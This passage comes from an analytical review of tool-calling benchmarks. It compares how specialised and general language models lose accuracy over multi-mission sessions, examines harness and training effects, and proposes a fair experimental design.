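| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | General | 73.0% | 40.2% | 32.8 |
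| ToolACE2-8B | Specialised | 72.3% | 39.8% | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 64.1% | 33.2% | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | General | 66.0% | 38.7% | 27.3 |
| Hammer2.1-7B | Specialised | 61.7% | 38.3% | 23.4 |
| xLAM-2-8B | Specialised | 52.7% | 34.0% | 18.8 |

At this size, the general models' scores fell slightly more on average, by 30.3 points compared with 27.0 for the specialised models. This isn't evidence that specialised models are steadier, because xLAM-2-8B started much lower, so its score could not fall as far. But ToolACE2-8B and Qwen3-8B-Thinking started and finished within a point of each other.

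The results for larger models are similar. xLAM-2-32B lost 30.9 points and the general Qwen2.5-32B lost 29.3, a difference of four missions out of 256. The Qwen result may actually be for the 72B model, because C³-Bench reports the same multi-tool scores for the 32B model that WildToolBench reports for the 72B. The drop in the 72B row is 29.7 points, so using that row instead would barely change the comparison.

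The 11 specialised models in the full results drop by a mean of only 19.5 points, but this average is misleading because the two smallest Hammer models start at about 26% and their scores have little room to fall.

These figures come from agents that could see the earlier tool calls, whereas the original claims seem to rest on the short record, which contains only the requests and final replies. C³-Bench reports scores for both records. Among models that completed more than 55% of opening missions, five specialised models lost an average of 34.6 points with the short record, and eight general ones lost 31.8. With the full record, the drops were 29.5 and 26.1 points. The specialised models therefore fell about three points further in both conditions, but all eight general models in this comparison are ones that WildToolBench calls proprietary. The published scores don't include any open general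 models with the short record.

One of those eight, Mistral Large, lost 104 of 256 missions between the first position and the fourth with the short record. xLAM-2-32B, which Yu and colleagues highlight for its strength on single missions, lost the same number.

### What the specialised models learned from

Yu and colleagues don't test an explanation for the gap, though they say it confirms that research has overlooked the effect of multiple missions. An obvious explanation is that developers train specialised models mostly on isolated calls, which would give the models plenty of practice at turning a complete request into a tool call but little at working out what a word like "there" refers to.

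Some training sets fit this description. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, report that multi-turn conversations made up about 2.5% of the 4,000 training examples for one tool-calling model, ToolRL, and about 1.1% of the 63,000 for another, Tool-N1. (This is a different team from the one behind TAE-Bench.)

The models in Yu's benchmarks fit it less well. Hammer's developers use function masking, which hides the names of tools during training so that the model has to read their descriptions. This should help with unfamiliar tools and do little for conversation, yet Hammer2.1-7B has the smallest drop of the four specialised models in the main table. Watt-tool-8b has the largest, even though the training method Yu and colleagues cite for it was designed for multi-turn agents. ToolACE is harder to place. The ToolACE and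 xLAM data apparently wasn't limited to isolated calls, since Liu and colleagues built both a set of isolated calls and a multi-turn set from it.

The clearest counterexample is xLAM-2. Its developers trained it on whole conversations between a simulated user and an agent, generated by a system called APIGen-MT. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) reports that they also used unreleased data, and excludes the model from its comparisons for that reason. Outsiders therefore can't calculate what share of the training data was conversations, but it was clearly substantial. xLAM-2-32B and xLAM-2-70B still lost 30.9 and 27.3 points in WildToolBench.

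xLAM-2 does very well on another multi-turn test. Cho, Jeong and Park (2026), in *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale*, list a reported score of 69.3% for xLAM-2-8B on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), compared with 60.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In WildToolBench, the same small model completed only 42.5% of missions, and the older Claude 4 Sonnet completed 56.5%. Practice with conversations may help mainly with conversations of a similar kind. Most BFCL missions can stand alone, while those in WildToolBench leave out something the agent has to recover.

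### New versions of the same model

The specialised models in Multi-Mission Tool Bench were also early ones. ToolACE-8B completed 27.93% of that benchmark's missions that depended on distant information (50 of 179). In C³-Bench, its successor ToolACE2-8B completed 37.43% (67 of 179) with the short record, which Multi-Mission Tool Bench seems to have used as well. GPT-4o scored 36.31% with the same record, so an 8B specialised model had caught up with it on the hardest kind of dependence.

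ToolACE2-8B also improved on omitted information, from 35.83% to 50.83%, and on clarifying missions, from 22.66% to 35.55%. The share of required calls it got right in serial and mixed missions rose from 9.55% to 39.03%. But its optimal path rate, the share of multi-tool missions completed in the fewest steps, fell from 24.07% to 15.77%.

Two generations of xLAM show a similar change. The older xLAM-7b completed 14.45% of single-tool missions in the first paper, and xLAM-2-8B completed 49.22% in the second with the short record. The two papers appeared a month apart, so a finding about "specialised agents" can go out of date as soon as developers release new versions. None of the specialised models in these benchmarks is newer than 2025.

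### How much the harness can change

DeepSeek-V3 completed 4.81% of parallel missions in Multi-Mission Tool Bench, and Yu and colleagues concluded that it had "a clear weakness in tool utilization". It completed 48.41% in C³-Bench and 52.87% in WildToolBench.

The later scores come from the full record and the first probably from the short one, but this can't explain much of the difference. Among the 19 models with published scores for both records, switching records changed the parallel score by at most 18.5 points. Some of DeepSeek-V3's early missions probably produced no usable result, since scores such as its 22.09% on single-tool missions don't correspond to any whole number out of 256. The most likely explanation is a fault in how the harness called the model or read its replies, although an update to the model could also have contributed.

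Llama 3.3 70B has a similar problem. It completed 0.64% of parallel missions in the first paper and no multi-tool missions in WildToolBench, where its overall accuracy was 14.1%, below the 25% baseline for an agent that never calls a tool. xLAM-2-70B, whose full name begins with "Llama", had an overall accuracy of 48.7%. It is more likely that the harness suited the specialised model and not the general one than that specialised training more than tripled accuracy.

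Yu and colleagues used each model's recommended format for tool calls if it had one. For the other models, they wrote a prompt that required tool calls to follow a particular structure with no other text, and ordinary replies to begin with "Assistant:". A model that interpreted the user's request correctly but added a sentence of explanation could fail the mission.

They also limited some open models to 512 tokens of output. In WildToolBench, these were the models that Yu and colleagues ran themselves because no official service was available. A tool call fits easily within 512 tokens, but a long passage of reasoning before it may not. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averaged 603 tokens per mission in C³-Bench, while DeepSeek-V3 averaged 111. The limit would therefore hurt general reasoning models more than specialised models that answer briefly. If later missions need more reasoning, it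 could also make some open general models appear to decline more steeply, which would make specialised models look better in the comparison above.

Liu and colleagues measured several harness effects directly by running the same models on BFCL's multi-turn tasks under different settings:

| Change in the harness | Effect on multi-turn accuracy |
|---|---|
| Different random seed | Up to about 3 points |
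| History as separate messages, not one block of text | 6 to 8 points higher |
| Model's earlier reasoning kept in the history | 2 to 5 points higher |
| Extra instructions for multi-turn work in the system prompt | 14.5 points higher for Qwen3-4B |

Any of the last three could produce a gap as large as the one between specialised and proprietary general models in WildToolBench. Changing the system prompt alone raised Qwen3-4B's score from 22.7% to 37.2%. Its single-turn accuracy rose only from 83.9% to 84.8%, so a tester using the weaker prompt would find the model good at isolated calls but poor at conversations.

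That profile is common among general models too. The next table gives BFCL scores that Liu and colleagues took from the official leaderboard, plus their own model, which they trained for tool calling:

| Model | Kind | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 84.9% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | General | 76.4% | 38.9% |
| Mistral Large | General | 83.3% | 14.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | General | 82.1% | 9.0% |
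| Nova 2 Lite | General | 83.9% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-4B after tool training | Specialised | 84.8% | 39.4% |

The five general models may have had a weaker prompt than the specialised one, so the table can't show which kind is better. It does show that models without specialised training can also have a large gap between single-turn and multi-turn scores.

### Differences that remain

The kinds of mistake differ more clearly than the rate of decline. About 31% of the errors by xLAM-2-70B and watt-tool-8b fall into a category that WildToolBench calls "Wrong Name / Missing Info", which seems to cover calls to the wrong tool and calls made without a necessary detail. Converting these shares into errors per 100 missions allows for the fact that some agents fail more often:

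| Agent | Wrong tool or missing information | Needless calls | Optimal path rate | Clarifying missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.8 | 6.5 | 41.08% | 39.45% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.3 | 7.5 | 38.59% | 33.59% |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 8.9 | 6.4 | 34.44% | 39.84% |
| Doubao-1.6-Thinking | 18.8 | 10.2 | 34.02% | 18.75% |
| ToolACE2-8B | 13.0 | 3.0 | 21.99% | 33.98% |
| xLAM-2-70B | 15.7 | 2.2 | 19.92% | 28.91% |
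| watt-tool-8b | 16.2 | 3.7 | 29.46% | 22.66% |
| Hammer2.1-7B | 8.4 | 6.7 | 21.58% | 30.47% |

The last four models in the table are specialised. Three of them choose the wrong tool more often than most general models, but Hammer2.1-7B does so less often than GPT-4o. Doubao-1.6-Thinking, a general model, has the highest rate of wrong tool choices.

The same three specialised models make few needless calls. Yu and colleagues call this a "pseudo-capability", because an agent that goes wrong at its first call never gets far enough to make an extra one. Early failures may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it, since ToolACE2-8B has about the same overall accuracy as GPT-4o and makes fewer than half as many needless calls per 100 missions.

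The most consistent difference is that specialised agents have lower optimal path rates, though some general models score below all four of them, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.00%. ToolACE2-8B and xLAM-2-70B have low rates because they often take extra steps on the parallel missions they complete, while watt-tool-8b and Hammer2.1-7B rarely take extra steps but fail more missions. Encouraging parallel calls would probably improve the first pair's rates but would do nothing for the second pair.

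On clarifying missions, the four specialised models average 29%, compared with 40% for the open general models in the main table and 42% for the proprietary ones. Part of this gap is probably due to size. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B completed 29% and 27%, much like specialised models of the same size. Qwen3-8B-Thinking reached 40%, so reasoning before acting may matter more here than specialisation. Two other models depart from the overall pattern: the specialised xLAM-2-32B completed 38.67%, and GPT-5 only 31.64%.

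Specialised models also have a strength that the overall scores hide. xLAM-2-70B completed 64.45% of single-tool missions, the highest score of all 57 models.

### The same model before and after training

To see what specialised training does, researchers can train a model further to call tools and compare it with the original. Several teams have done this with BFCL's multi-turn tasks, where the agent has to get a whole conversation right. Comparing GPT-4o with ToolACE2-8B can't isolate the effect of specialised training, because the two models differ in almost everything else.

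Liu and colleagues tested the isolated-calls explanation most directly, by training one copy of Qwen3-4B on about 700 isolated examples and another on about 700 multi-turn ones. Cho and colleagues trained two reasoning versions of Qwen3 on APIGen-MT data, on Nvidia's Nemotron data and on conversations they generated themselves. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) describes training a model to diagnose and repair failed calls. *Close the Loop* (2025) compares a model called InfTool-32B with the general model Qwen2.5-32B.

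| Starting model | Further training | Multi-turn accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Isolated calls | 22.7% → 20.2% | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | Multi-turn examples | 22.7% → 15.9% | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | Repairing failed calls | 16.25% → 20.75% | *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | APIGen-MT data | 48.1% → 50.9% | Cho and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | APIGen-MT data | 53.8% → 53.8% | Cho and colleagues |
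| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | Nemotron data | 53.8% → 46.0% | Cho and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | Their own conversations | 53.8% → 55.5% | Cho and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-32B | InfTool | 32.0% → 59.0% | *Close the Loop* |

The effect of tool training ranges from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 27. Only the first row fits the explanation neatly. After training on isolated calls, Qwen3-4B got slightly better at single-turn tasks (from 88.5% to 89.5% on one set) and slightly worse at multi-turn ones, but training on conversations did more than twice as much damage. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model learned bad habits from early mistakes in the multi-turn examples, so the quality of the examples may matter more than whether they are conversations. Each result comes from a single training run.

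The final model was trained on a larger and more carefully chosen multi-turn set. On ACEBench, a separate test of tool use, its score rose from 64.7% to 79.5% in one multi-turn category and from 66.5% to 80.0% in the matching single-turn category. These similar gains suggest that tool training did not mainly teach the model to handle isolated requests. An earlier version trained on less data scored 66.0% overall, barely above the untrained model's 65.4%.

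APIGen-MT data also helped or did no harm in customer service tests. Cho and colleagues report that it raised the smaller Qwen3 model's score on the telecoms part of τ²-Bench from 21.1% to 30.7%, and the larger one's from 22.8% to 33.3%. For the 32B version of xLAM-2, they list reported scores of 45.0% on airline tasks and 64.3% on retail tasks, but no score for the model before training. The xLAM-2 scores probably come from the older τ-bench, which has no telecoms tasks.

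*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that ordinary tool training can harm a small model in ways that average scores can hide. The training raised the model's success on multi-turn conversations from 26.0% to 35.5%, and from 15.5% to 22.5% when the user left out a required detail. On single-turn prompts, however, the trained model gained 157 correct answers and lost 272. In half of the losses, it called a tool when none could serve the request. Every training request that resembled a tool's topic had led to a call, so the model had unlearned when to decline. A later version, trained on requests that only nearly match a tool, beat the original model on average.

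This resembles the behaviour of specialised models in C³-Bench, most of which became worse at plain replies when they could see earlier tool calls. It also suggests that developers can reduce the problem by changing the training examples.

Results also depend on whose history the agent continues from. *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents* (2026) reports on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models before and after training. With a correct history, their average success rate on turns that needed a tool rose from 17.8% to 23.7%. When the models had to continue from their own earlier output, the best of them after training completed the tool calls in only eight workflows (10.4%), and both Gemma models completed none. A gain measured on a reference history may therefore bring little improvement in use. The results aren't evidence that training made the models less robust, because none of them had completed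 the tool calls in any workflow before training.

Two specialised models can also differ more from each other than either does from a general one. In *Trajectory2Gym* (2026), two 8B models trained for tool use each score 68% on BFCL's basic multi-turn tasks, above the 60% reported for GPT-5.5. On τ²-Bench, however, one scores 47.5 points lower than the other. A general claim about specialised agents is therefore unlikely to predict how a particular one will perform.

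None of these experiments reports accuracy by position, so they can't show whether training changes how fast accuracy declines. Gholami and colleagues do report it in ToolTurns, but they tested only general agents. Their code accepts any model that runs behind a standard interface, so adding a specialised agent and the model it was trained from should take little extra programming.

### Designing a fair comparison

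A fair test starts with one general model and makes several versions of it, all the same size:

1. the original model;
2. a version with further training on isolated tool calls;
3. a version with the same amount of training on tool-using conversations;
4. a version with the same amount of ordinary training that involves no tools.

The last version is a control, because any further training might make a model worse at following a conversation. The tester should train each version more than once, since a single run may be unusually good or bad.

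All versions need the same tools, system prompt, output limit and treatment of earlier reasoning. The format for tool calls is harder to equalise, because a format that one version saw throughout its training may be new to another. Running every version in both its own recommended format and a shared one would show how much of any gap between versions comes from the format. Before the main test, the tester should check that each version can make a simple call, send two calls at once and reply without a tool. That check would probably have caught the problems with DeepSeek-V3 and Llama.

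The tester should also give every version the same generous reasoning budget and report how often a reply reaches the limit. WildToolBench includes seven sizes of Qwen3, each with and without reasoning. Turning reasoning on reduced the drop by about five points for the 4B and 32B models, increased it by about five for the 8B model and 12 for the 0.6B, and hardly changed it for the other three.

Each mission should have a complete form, which states everything the agent needs, and a dependent form, which relies on earlier missions. The general and specialised versions of the agent should attempt both forms early and late in the session, with a reference history and with their own. Otherwise the test can't show whether specialised training makes an agent worse at understanding the user or worse at recovering from its mistakes.

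The main result is the *extra drop*, the specialised version's drop minus the original model's:

extra drop = (S₁ − S₄) − (B₁ − B₄)

Suppose the original (base) model's accuracy falls from 70% on the first mission to 41% on the fourth, while the specialised version's falls from 76% to 43%. The specialised version drops four percentage points more but is still more accurate on the fourth mission. The tester should therefore report all four accuracies, since a steeper decline isn't a reason to reject an agent that remains more accurate.

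Detecting a difference of a few points requires a large test. If the two versions get different results on about a quarter of the missions at each position, 256 sessions give a margin of error of about nine points for the extra drop. Detecting a four-point gap would take roughly 1,200 sessions. Repeating each session several times would also show whether specialised training makes an agent less consistent.
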